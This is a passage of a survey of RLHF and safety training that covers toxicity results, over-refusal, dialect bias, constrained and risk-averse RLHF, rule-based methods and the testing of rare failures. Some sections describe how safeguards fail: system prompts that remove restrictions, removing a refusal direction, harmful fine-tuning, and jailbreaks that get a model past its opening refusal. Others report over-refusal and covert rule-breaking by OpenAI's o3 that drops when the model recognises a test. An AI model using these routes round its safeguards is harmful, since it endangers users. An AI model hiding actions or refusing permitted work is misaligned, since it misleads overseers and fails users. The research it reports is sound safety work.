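People also rated continuations of 1,729 openings. They found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt included an instruction to be respectful, and about as toxic otherwise. They rated the SFT model the least toxic of all, but its continuations fitted the openings worst and people liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or broken text.

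In this experiment, therefore, reinforcement learning did not clearly reduce toxicity below the level SFT had reached. Its main benefit was text that people preferred. Simpler methods could also reduce toxicity substantially. Gehman and colleagues had cut GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 48% to 23% by continuing its pretraining on non-toxic web text. Blocking a list of offensive words reduced it only to 43%.

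### The larger reductions in Llama 2-Chat and GPT-4

Meta reported a far larger improvement a year later in *Llama 2* (2023). It tested its models on ToxiGen, which is built around statements about minority groups, and scored their outputs with a classifier other than the Perspective API. The largest pretrained model, with 70 billion parameters, gave toxic outputs 24.60% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the finished chat model.

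With a result so close to zero, the test can barely distinguish one good model from another. Meta's own researchers also wrote about 2,000 prompts to provoke unsafe answers. The 34-billion-parameter chat model broke the safety rules on 4.45% of them, though its ToxiGen rate was 0.02%. Violations were relatively common in the unqualified-advice category, which includes medical advice, partly because the models sometimes left out a disclaimer, such as a statement that they were not professionals.

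Falcon, a rival model, broke the rules slightly less often, on 3.88% of the prompts, but most of its answers were only one or two sentences long, and the raters found many of them unhelpful. Its low rate of violations may partly reflect how little it wrote, as with the SFT version of InstructGPT.

Meta also had more than 350 people search for weaknesses and used their findings in further training. At first, each person found an average of 1.8 prompts an hour that made the seven-billion-parameter model break the rules. After several rounds, the average fell to 0.45. This is better evidence of practical progress than the ToxiGen result because people were looking for failures, although persistent testers still found them.

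OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was also 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content. GPT-3.5 had already been trained on human feedback, so these differences do not show the effect of RLHF itself. Even a rate of 0.73% can matter over repeated use. If each continuation independently had this chance of being toxic, about one prompt in six would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

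Other teams found more modest gains on different prompts. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024), toxic outputs fell from 9.2% for Llama 2 7B to 6.3% for its chat version, though the chat version had the higher rate on three of the six sets of prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 7.8% to 4.1%. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on prompts with malicious intent. Llama 2-Chat 70B had the lowest toxicity score, 17.9, which was still far above the near-zero result on ToxiGen.

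Like InstructGPT, GPT-4 could be steered toward or away from toxic output. It sometimes declined to continue toxic prompts, but *DecodingTrust* (2023) found that system prompts written to remove its restrictions pushed its toxicity probability to almost 100%.

### A null result, and why the findings differ

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found almost no overall change in toxicity. Using about 100,000 comparisons from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, they trained four open models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred answers and then with either PPO or DPO. On about 1,200 prompts chosen because they tend to provoke toxic text, expected maximum toxicity over five continuations rose slightly after SFT and fell slightly after the second stage. The net change was probably within the margin of error.

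The training data help explain this. The Perspective API rated 5.7% of the preferred answers as toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT trained the models to imitate the preferred answers, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO then used comparisons between preferred and rejected answers, which usually favoured the less toxic one. The two effects roughly cancelled out. In InstructGPT, by contrast, contractors wrote the SFT examples, and SFT lowered toxicity.

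The main results come from quite different comparisons:

| Comparison | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and InstructGPT | Web sentences, with a request for respect | About 25% fewer toxic outputs |
| Llama 2 70B before and after all fine-tuning | Statements about minority groups | 24.60% to 0.01% |
| Llama 2 7B before and after all fine-tuning | A mixture of six sets | 9.2% to 6.3% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Web sentences | 6.48% to 0.73% |
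| Four small open models before and after RLHF | Web sentences likely to provoke toxicity | No clear change |

The prompts matter because continuing an abusive sentence is a different task from answering a question. A model that continues the sentence faithfully will often produce abuse, whereas a chat model may refuse. The training data also matter. Meta and OpenAI collected examples aimed at safety and used separate safety scores during training, while Li and colleagues used a general-purpose dataset.

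The baselines also differ. Meta compared a raw pretrained model with one that had gone through every stage of fine-tuning, so its figure combines the effects of SFT, reinforcement learning and other safety training. Li and colleagues measured each stage separately. Their experiment is better for judging standard RLHF, but their models were small and their reward model was only 69% accurate.

Together, these results suggest that preference training can greatly reduce toxic language if the data consistently favour answers without it. The method does not inherently favour polite answers, so a developer who needs a model to avoid a particular harm should check that the training comparisons penalise that harm. A general instruction to prefer better answers may not be enough.

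### What changes inside the model

A model could become less toxic by losing the ability to produce toxic text, or by keeping it but using it less. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined which of these happens when a medium-sized version of GPT-2 is trained with DPO.

A language model passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds to those numbers. Many of these additions come from units called neurons. A neuron compares the list with a stored pattern, its key, to determine how strongly it responds. It then adds a second stored pattern, its value, in proportion to that response. Some values raise the probability of particular words.

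Lee, Bai and colleagues first trained a simple classifier to separate toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's internal numbers. This gave them a toxic direction, a pattern of numbers associated with toxic text. They then found neurons whose values pointed in a similar direction and confirmed that many of them promoted swear words and insults.

DPO cut the average toxicity score on difficult prompts by more than half. The model's weights barely changed and the toxic values were still there, but small changes throughout the model shifted its activations away from the patterns that trigger the toxic neurons. Multiplying the keys of just seven neurons by ten undid the improvement. For example, if training reduces a neuron's input from 2 to 0.2, multiplying its key by ten brings the input back to 2, so the neuron adds its toxic value at full strength again.

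Later work supports the finding that DPO reduces toxicity through small, widely spread adjustments, but indicates that lower activity in a few toxic neurons cannot account for most of the effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues studied four models, including Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Lower activity in toxic neurons explained only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across many neurons, some of which pushed the output away from toxicity.

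Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found something similar for refusals in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models, they identified a single direction in the internal activations that was closely tied to refusing. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This also suggests that fine-tuning can leave harmful abilities in place while controlling when the model uses them, which helps explain why later changes can erode safety training.

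These studies don't show what happens in the largest commercial models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. The toxicity experiments also used DPO, and PPO may change a model differently. Still, the findings give developers a reason not to treat a low toxicity score as proof that a model can no longer produce toxic text.

### Refusing harmless requests

Refusals score well on toxicity tests, so a model that answered every prompt with "I can't help with that" would have a toxicity score close to zero but be useless. Researchers use the term "over-refusal" for declining a request that the model should have answered.

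Meta acknowledged that its safety tuning of Llama 2-Chat sometimes "goes too far", so the model declines some reasonable requests or adds too many warnings. One cause was context distillation, in which Meta put a safety instruction before a prompt, collected the model's more cautious answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. On ordinary prompts, this increased wrongful refusals and made some good answers vague. Meta therefore used the technique only on adversarial prompts and kept the new answer only if its safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

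Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to measure how often models refuse safe requests. Many of its 250 safe prompts resemble dangerous ones. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is a routine programming question. The test also includes 200 unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well by answering everything. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2-Chat refused more than a third of the safe prompts outright. Removing the system prompt reduced the refusals considerably but did not eliminate them, so both the training and the system prompt contributed.

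Over-refusal probably arises in much the same way as the reward model's preference for long answers. If most training prompts containing the word "kill" deserve a refusal, a model can learn to refuse whenever the word appears. OpenAI tried to prevent this in GPT-4 by having models rewrite forbidden requests into very similar but acceptable ones. It then used separate rule-based scores to check that GPT-4 did not refuse them.

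In high-stakes work, a refusal can itself do harm. A nurse who asks what dose of a painkiller is lethal may be checking whether a patient has taken too much. A crisis counsellor may need to discuss methods of suicide to judge how urgent the danger is. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 followed its policies on sensitive requests, including medical advice and self-harm, 29% more often than GPT-3.5. A supplier to a hospital would still need clinicians to write tests that include both requests the model should answer and requests it should refuse.

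### Effects on minority dialects

Classifiers often mistake features of a dialect for signs of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues report that the Perspective API too often gives high toxicity scores to African American English and to text by and about gay and transgender people. In Jigsaw's early tests, even "I am a gay man" received a toxic score.

These errors can affect a language model well before RLHF. Several developers have filtered their pretraining data by toxicity score, which removes more of some communities' writing than others'. The resulting models are likely to handle those communities' language less well. If the developers then test the finished model with the same classifier, they cannot detect this loss from the score.

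Reward models can introduce a similar bias during RLHF. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on texts in African American English and in the English of most white Americans. The models matched human preferences about four percentage points less often on the texts in African American English, and they often gave those texts lower scores than equivalent texts in the other dialect. A policy trained on such scores would learn to avoid African American English even when the user writes in it.

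Training on human feedback can also make prejudice harder to see. Li and colleagues tested how often their models agreed with stereotyped statements about various groups. Agreement rose from less than 40% before training to more than 80% afterwards, mostly during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researchers suspect that the models had become sycophantic.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for less obvious prejudice in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in *Nature*. They gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. For example, one text about bad dreams contained "they be feelin too real" and its partner contained "they feel too real". Neither text mentioned race. They then asked the models to describe the speaker or make a decision about that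 person.

The models associated African American English with more negative traits than people had expressed about African Americans in any of the past surveys used for comparison. They matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a short text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When choosing between life imprisonment and death for a murderer, they chose death for 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers.

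Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to examine the role of human feedback. GPT-3.5 gave much more favourable answers when asked directly about Black people, but its hidden prejudice against the dialect was no weaker. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of human feedback. However, preference training would be expected to produce this result, since labellers easily notice an openly racist statement but cannot see a bias that appears only when someone compares many decisions.

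This kind of prejudice could affect a medical assistant that decides how urgently patients need care. Asking the assistant for its views on race would probably produce an acceptable answer without revealing the prejudice. To detect it, the supplier would have to repeatedly describe the same symptoms in both dialects and check whether the assistant gave them the same priority.

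## Training with explicit safety constraints and written rules

Many failures of RLHF come from what developers train the model to maximise, so a better objective might prevent them without any safeguard outside the model. Developers can score harm separately from helpfulness and set a limit on the harm score. They can also train the model to improve its worst answers rather than its average answer, or write rules and train the model to follow them.

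### Two goals in one score

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, illustrate the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The more helpful answer is complete and well organised, while the less harmful one refuses and mentions the legal risks. If a labeller can record only one preference, the reward model can't learn which quality decided the choice.

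Labellers also agree less when they have to weigh helpfulness and safety together. In the team's data, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on overall preference. PPO training on the overall preferences made the model more helpful but reduced harm much less than training on separate helpfulness and safety preferences.

Training with separate helpfulness and harm scores requires a way to combine them. The simplest way is to multiply the harm score by a fixed weight and subtract the result from the helpfulness score. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the middle values of 1 and 2 gave worse results than a weight that changed during training.

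### How Safe RLHF adjusts the penalty for harm

In Safe RLHF, labellers first mark each answer as safe or harmful, using a list of 14 kinds of harm that includes self-harm and privacy violations. They then rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers.

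The cost model also learns from the safe and harmful labels. An extra term in its loss pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Zero therefore serves as the boundary between safe and harmful answers, whereas an ordinary reward model's scores have no natural zero.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every possible answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limited the average instead:

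maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ limit

To solve this, they train the policy to maximise a combined objective, in which λ is a multiplier that sets the current price of harm:

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − limit)

After each change to the policy, the software also updates the multiplier:

ln λ(new) = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

Here α sets how fast λ changes. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and the penalty for harm increases. If it is below the limit, λ falls and training gives more weight to helpfulness.

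In the third round of training, the team used a limit of −3, a starting λ of 1 and an α of 0.04. If the average cost is −1, 2 points too high, the update adds 0.08 to ln λ and raises λ to 1.083. An answer might have helpfulness 1 point better than expected and cost 0.95 points worse. Before the update, its combined advantage is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, so training makes it more likely. After the update, the advantage is 1 − 1.083 × 0.95, or about −0.03, so training makes it less likely. If the average cost then drops to −5, the next update lowers λ to about 0.99.

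Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an open model. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the successful prompts to the training set. Human raters judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. The raters also found the final model more helpful. It gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness, which would mean winning about 89% of comparisons with the original, and 238 for harmlessness, which would mean winning about 80%.

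These results are good evidence that training can reduce harm without making a model useless. But the starting model was unusually easy to improve, the tests covered only single questions, and one answer in 41 was still harmful. Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after the model.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) extends it without changing the model's weights, by balancing reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

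### What a limit on the average allows

Suppose one assistant is mildly rude in 10% of its answers, and each rude answer has a cost of 1. Another is always polite, but one answer in 10,000 recommends a fatal dose, which has a cost of 1,000. All their other answers have a cost of 0. Both assistants average 0.1 per answer, so any limit on average cost that accepts one also accepts the other.

Safe RLHF also lets very safe answers offset harmful ones, because it limits the average cost and safe answers have negative costs. If 99 answers each have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of 96, the average is −3, which is the limit in the third round. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, make the same objection to limiting an average.

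A learned cost model may penalize the dangerous assistant even less. It learns from comparisons, which show that a fatal dose is worse than an insult but not how much worse. If it assigned a cost of 1 to the insult and 10 to the fatal dose, the dangerous assistant's average cost would be 0.001, a hundredth of the rude assistant's.

### Training on the worst answers

One alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages only the worst α share of outcomes. This α is unrelated to the one in the multiplier update. The table shows CVaR for the two assistants.

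| Answers included | Rude assistant | Dangerous assistant |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Worst 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worst 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Worst 0.01% | 1 | 1,000 |

CVaR distinguishes the assistants only if α is small enough. At α = 20%, both have the same CVaR, because the worst fifth of answers includes all the harm either assistant does.

Chaudhary and colleagues built CVaR into PPO. Their method, risk-averse RLHF, scores a batch of answers and updates the policy on all of them at first, then gradually narrows the selection to those with the lowest rewards. If the policy trained only on failures from the start, it would see too few good answers to learn from.

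The main tests of the method used GPT-2, which had to continue film reviews positively and web comments without toxicity. On the hardest prompts from one set of comments, the method's average non-toxicity score was 2.06, compared with 1.69 for standard RLHF, and the scores varied little between the three training runs. The gain on film reviews was larger, from −1.16 to −0.44, but the runs differed so much that its size is uncertain.

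The experiment shows an improvement on difficult prompts, but it does not show that the method prevents rare failures on ordinary ones. When the team compared settings, it kept between 20% and 40% of each batch. If the model recommended a fatal dose only once in 10,000 answers, a batch of a few hundred would usually contain no such answer, so the method would have nothing to correct.

A risk-averse model may be too cautious for casual use. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (September 2026), Liu, Wu and colleagues therefore train one policy that takes α as an input, so an operator can set its caution without retraining. A hospital could use a low α for questions about drugs and a higher one for drafting letters. The single policy performed about as well as policies trained separately for each level. Feeding α into the model's weights controlled its caution more reliably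 than stating the desired level in the prompt.

Liu, Wu and colleagues' method measures the worst answers to each prompt, which is closer to what high-stakes use requires than selecting the hardest prompts. But it still has to learn from samples, and developers would need to sample about 10,000 answers to a prompt, on average, to see one from the worst 0.01%. The researchers prove that performance at untrained levels of α stays close to the best possible, but the proof applies only between the lowest and highest levels used in training and assumes that the policy does well at the trained levels.

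### Limiting the whole distribution

Developers can compare costs across the whole distribution instead of choosing one α. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a strict standard, first-order stochastic dominance. Applied to cost, it requires that the new policy exceed any given cost no more often than the reference model does, so the policy couldn't make up for more fatal doses with fewer insults.

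The training objective of their method, RAD, is looser. It sorts the costs of the new policy and the reference model from lowest to highest, then adds up the reductions where the new policy is better, without subtracting the increases where it is worse. The total must be at least 10 points. A policy that lowered costs by 11 points for 99% of the distribution would pass with 10.89 points, even if the worst 1% became much more harmful. The proof that risk falls by the full required amount applies only if the new policy is nowhere worse than the reference model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues say this condition is typically close to being met by the end of training.

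RAD can give more weight to the worst answers. The researchers tested seven weightings on a three-billion-parameter model and used the cost model to judge whether answers were safe. Safe RLHF produced safe answers 93% of the time. Five weightings did better, with 94% to 97%, and two did worse, with 88% and 92%. The CVaR weighting reached 97% but produced less helpful answers than Safe RLHF.

They also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as an independent judge. The CVaR version beat Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts, lost on 24.9% and tied on the rest. Both figures varied by about seven percentage points between training runs, so this difference could easily be chance. A version with exponentially increasing weights had a clearer advantage, winning on 28.0% of prompts and losing on 19.9%.

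### A safety test with a stated confidence

Even a limit on average cost can fail if developers measure the average on too few answers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. They set aside some prompts before training, train the model under a stricter limit than the real one, and then test it on the prompts they set aside. The model passes if

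average cost + t × standard deviation / √n ≤ limit

where n is the number of test prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the model fails, the procedure returns no model, and the developers might go back to an earlier one.

Suppose the limit is 0 and the developers accept a 10% chance of wrongly passing a model, which makes t about 1.28. With an average cost of −0.2, a standard deviation of 5 and 4,000 test prompts, the left side is about −0.1 and the model passes. With 400 prompts, the left side would be about +0.12 and the model would fail.

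The procedure is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose average harm score exceeds the limit. This doesn't mean that 90% of answers are safe, and it doesn't limit how harmful a single answer can be. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and hostile users can deliberately write prompts that don't.

The test also assumes that the measured average is normally distributed, which may not hold when grave harms are rare. Suppose the limit is 0.05, so the dangerous assistant, with its average of 0.1, should fail. There is a 67% chance that none of its answers to 4,000 prompts recommends a fatal dose. The measured average and standard deviation would then both be zero, and the assistant would pass. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues offer another test, based on Hoeffding's inequality, that requires only a known range of costs. But with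 costs from 0 to 1,000, that test would add about 17 points to the measured average, so even a harmless model would fail.

In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the safety limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time. But every model passed the safety test, so the trials didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. In another experiment, with one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 and more harmful on 29.

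### Every guarantee depends on the cost model

All these methods use a learned model to measure harm or low quality. If the cost model gives a wrong drug dose a score of −4 because the answer is calm and polite, Safe RLHF treats the answer as safe, RAD does not place it among the worst answers, and HC-RLHF can certify a model that often gives it. Risk-averse RLHF has the same problem when its reward model overrates such an answer.

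In the last round of Safe RLHF, the cost model disagreed with the human safety labels on about 14% of test answers. The labellers were crowdworkers rather than clinicians, so their labels may miss medical errors.

HC-RLHF's cost model leaves out the term that separates safe answers from harmful ones, so its zero point is arbitrary. An average cost below zero therefore doesn't mean that people would call the average answer harmless. RAD depends less on the zero point because it compares two models using the same scores.

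Both teams trained their cost models on *BeaverTails* (2023), a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, and then used them for much of the evaluation. An error in a cost model would therefore affect both the training and the measured safety. The comparisons by GPT models are more independent, although these models also make mistakes.

### Training on written rules

Developers can also write rules and have a language model apply them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, starts with a model trained only to be helpful. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a principle drawn from a short list, and rewrites it. Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers gives a less harmful model.

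In the next stage, this model writes pairs of answers, and another model judges which answer in each pair better fits a principle. These judgements replace human labels for harm, though people still supply the comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. It was also less evasive and tended to explain its objections instead of just declining. With too much training, however, it over-optimised against the AI judge and began to scold users or add stock phrases of comfort.

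Broad principles leave the judge a lot of room for interpretation. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) split the rules into simple statements that a model can mark as true or false, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer is judgmental". A small formula converts these marks into points, which are added to an ordinary helpfulness score.

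If a person mentions wanting to hurt themselves, the helpfulness model might give a scolding refusal 1.5 points and a kind refusal 1 point. If the rules deduct 2 points for judgmental language, the scolding refusal drops to −0.5 and training favours the kind one. In OpenAI's tests, this method scored 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback. Developers can also change a rule without collecting new labels, which helps when a hospital updates its guidance.

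In both methods, the judge applies the rules and the model being trained learns only from the results. Deliberative alignment teaches the rules to the model itself. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) give a reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant safety rules. The model reasons through the rules in writing before it answers, and a judge model selects the best examples. The researchers then remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on these examples, so it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In the reinforcement learning stage, the judge scores only the final answers, to avoid rewarding reasoning that merely looks good.

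This method is perhaps the best argument for improving safety through training. A model that can reason about why a rule exists may be better able to apply it to requests unlike any in its training data than a model that has only learned which answers score well. The OpenAI team reported that the method made models harder to jailbreak and also reduced needless refusals, although improving one usually worsens the other.

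Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, used the method to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information from users. In tests unlike the training examples, the training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, or one in 250. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

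### Which errors pass to an AI judge

Written rules and separate scores remove some of the errors in human feedback. Labellers no longer have to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm. An AI judge doesn't get tired or rush, and developers can read the rules it applies. Having the judge decide whether each separate statement is true also makes it harder for length or a confident tone to influence the whole score.

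Other errors remain, including a preference for confident answers in a judge trained on human approval. A judge can also misapply a vague rule in the same direction across thousands of cases. If the judge and the policy come from the same base model, they may share gaps in knowledge, and the judge will then approve the policy's mistakes. Rules also don't help with harms that their writers didn't foresee.

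A rule can require an answer about a child's drug dose to state the unit and advise checking with a pharmacist. A judge can verify both without knowing whether the dose is right. To check the dose itself, developers could give the judge the hospital's drug reference, so that it only has to compare two numbers. They have no such reference for a veiled hint at suicide, and a judge that misses the hint will reward a policy that also misses it.

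## Why good average behaviour is not enough when failures are costly

A model that gives one dangerous answer in 100,000 has an excellent average, but at a million answers a day it gives about ten dangerous ones daily. Better training objectives can lower that rate. A hospital using the model also needs to know the rate, and very low rates are hard to measure.

### How many tests a low failure rate requires

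Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 100,000 answers. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests would be

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100,000 uses, a developer needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the requirement rises to about 474,000. In general, the number of failure-free tests needed is about three divided by the failure rate, so a perfect score on 300 questions rules out only failure rates above 1%.

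The tests also have to be independent. A developer could collect 300,000 answers by asking 3,000 questions 100 times each, but a model that gets a question right once will usually get it right again. If the correlation between answers to the same question is only 0.1, those 300,000 answers carry about as much information as 27,500 independent ones.

Someone then has to judge the answers. At two minutes each, clinicians would need 10,000 hours to check them all. A language model could make the first pass, and its false alarms would add little work. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, clinicians could review the 300 flagged answers in ten hours. Missed failures are a bigger problem. A judge that misses half of them doubles the number of tests required, and more testing won't reveal a type of error that the judge always misses.

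Developers can test for rare failures with fewer conversations if they test known dangers separately. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 with a counselling service contains a veiled hint at suicide, and the model misses 1% of these hints. It then fails in one conversation in 100,000. If testers write about 300 conversations containing such hints and the model handles all of them correctly, they can say with 95% confidence that it misses less than 1%. However, the invented hints must be as hard to notice as real ones, and the method works only for dangers that someone has thought of.

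Real use provides much more data. A service with a million conversations a day reaches 300,000 conversations in about seven hours. But its failures affect real people, and the developer learns of them only if someone notices. A hospital whose staff ask 1,000 questions a day would take 300 days to reach 300,000 questions. The supplier may replace the model before then, and an update can change a model's behaviour within days, as the GPT-4o rollback showed.

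### Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Nobody can test every situation, so developers rely partly on good behaviour carrying over to new ones. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested how well it carries over after SFT and after RLHF. They trained seven-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. They also tested existing instruction-following models on two unfamiliar sets of instructions, the harder of which required several steps per instruction. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer.

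RLHF did better than SFT on every set, familiar or not. But it started from a higher level, and its performance fell about as much as SFT's on the news articles and the easier instructions. It fell much less than SFT's only on the harder instructions. This is encouraging for chat assistants, because users often ask for things that the training data did not include. However, GPT-4's judgements measure how good answers usually are, and are of little use for assessing rare failures.

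RLHF also made the answers less varied. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs and found that the RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on logical contradictions between summaries, showed no real difference. Increasing the KL penalty reduced variety further, although it might have been expected to preserve it.

Less variety in a drug-dose assistant's answers is useful when the usual answer is right, but when it is wrong, asking again will probably produce the same mistake. Repeating a test question also reveals less about such a model, so testers need to ask more distinct questions rather than collect more answers to each one.

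Training data can matter as much as the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making benchmarks when the training prompts varied and the examples included written reasoning. Models trained on a fixed prompt learned to depend on its wording. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) supports this with a theoretical result that SFT generalises to new problems if the methods those problems require were common enough in the training data.

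The loss of variety also occurs in reinforcement learning without human feedback. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics narrowed the model's choice of tokens, while SFT widened it. The model trained with reinforcement learning also left more problems unsolved after repeated attempts.

### Safety training that acts on the first few words

A fairly superficial change can make a model refuse harmful requests reliably in tests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. The model gave no harmful answers, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". By the arithmetic above, this perfect score is still compatible with a failure rate of 0.9% on such requests.

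The pretrained version of the same model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Forcing its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate to 2.1%. A pretrained model will normally continue a refusal once it has started, so safety training can achieve most of its effect just by changing how answers begin.

Qi and colleagues found signs that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. They compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions on harmful answers, and the KL divergence between them was far higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained models often continued it, and they did so more than half the time when enough of it was already written. Many jailbreaks work by getting a model past its usual opening refusal.

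Standard training teaches the model to open with a refusal but does little to teach it to stop a harmful answer it has already begun. In SFT, the example refusals almost always refuse from the start, and hardly any begin with dangerous instructions and then stop. In reinforcement learning, once the policy nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces harmful openings, so it has few chances to learn to recover from them.

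Later fine-tuning can quickly undo safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and 87.9% after six. The probabilities of the first few tokens in its answers changed most. Qi and colleagues also cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. A supplier that adapts a chat model to write discharge letters could therefore make it less safe by accident, and tests of its letters would not show this. The supplier needs to repeat the original safety tests after every round of fine-tuning.

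Several remedies seem promising. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made the models harder to manipulate. They also designed a form of fine-tuning that limits changes to how the model begins its answers, so that the original safety training lasts longer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training with DPO in stages suppressed unsafe answers well beyond the first tokens. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the effect was about 2.7 times as strong as with standard DPO, averaged over three models.

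*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the model's internal activations at that point. These activations clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation became clearer as the answer grew longer. The model had evidently kept information about the harm but did not use it in its ordinary output.

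The models that Qi and colleagues tested are now old. A newer model that reasons through safety rules before it answers, as in deliberative alignment, may depend less on its opening words. Developers should treat shallow safety training as a fault to test for rather than a permanent limit of RLHF.

### A theorem about rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that if training makes a bad behaviour rare but not impossible, some prompt will bring it out. RLHF appears to meet that condition, since the exact solution of its objective never reduces an answer's probability to zero.

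Their theorem treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P(text) = α × P_bad(text) + (1 − α) × P_good(text)

Here α is the weight of the bad source before the model has read any prompt. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- The bad source behaves badly after every possible prompt. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average score is never above some negative number γ.
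- The two sources remain distinguishable. Each further sentence written by the bad source favours it over the good one by more than β nats on average.

A prompt then serves as evidence about which source is writing. By Bayes' rule, each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly e^β. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt will bring the model's average score to within ε of γ, or lower, and that its length in sentences need be no more than about

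(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

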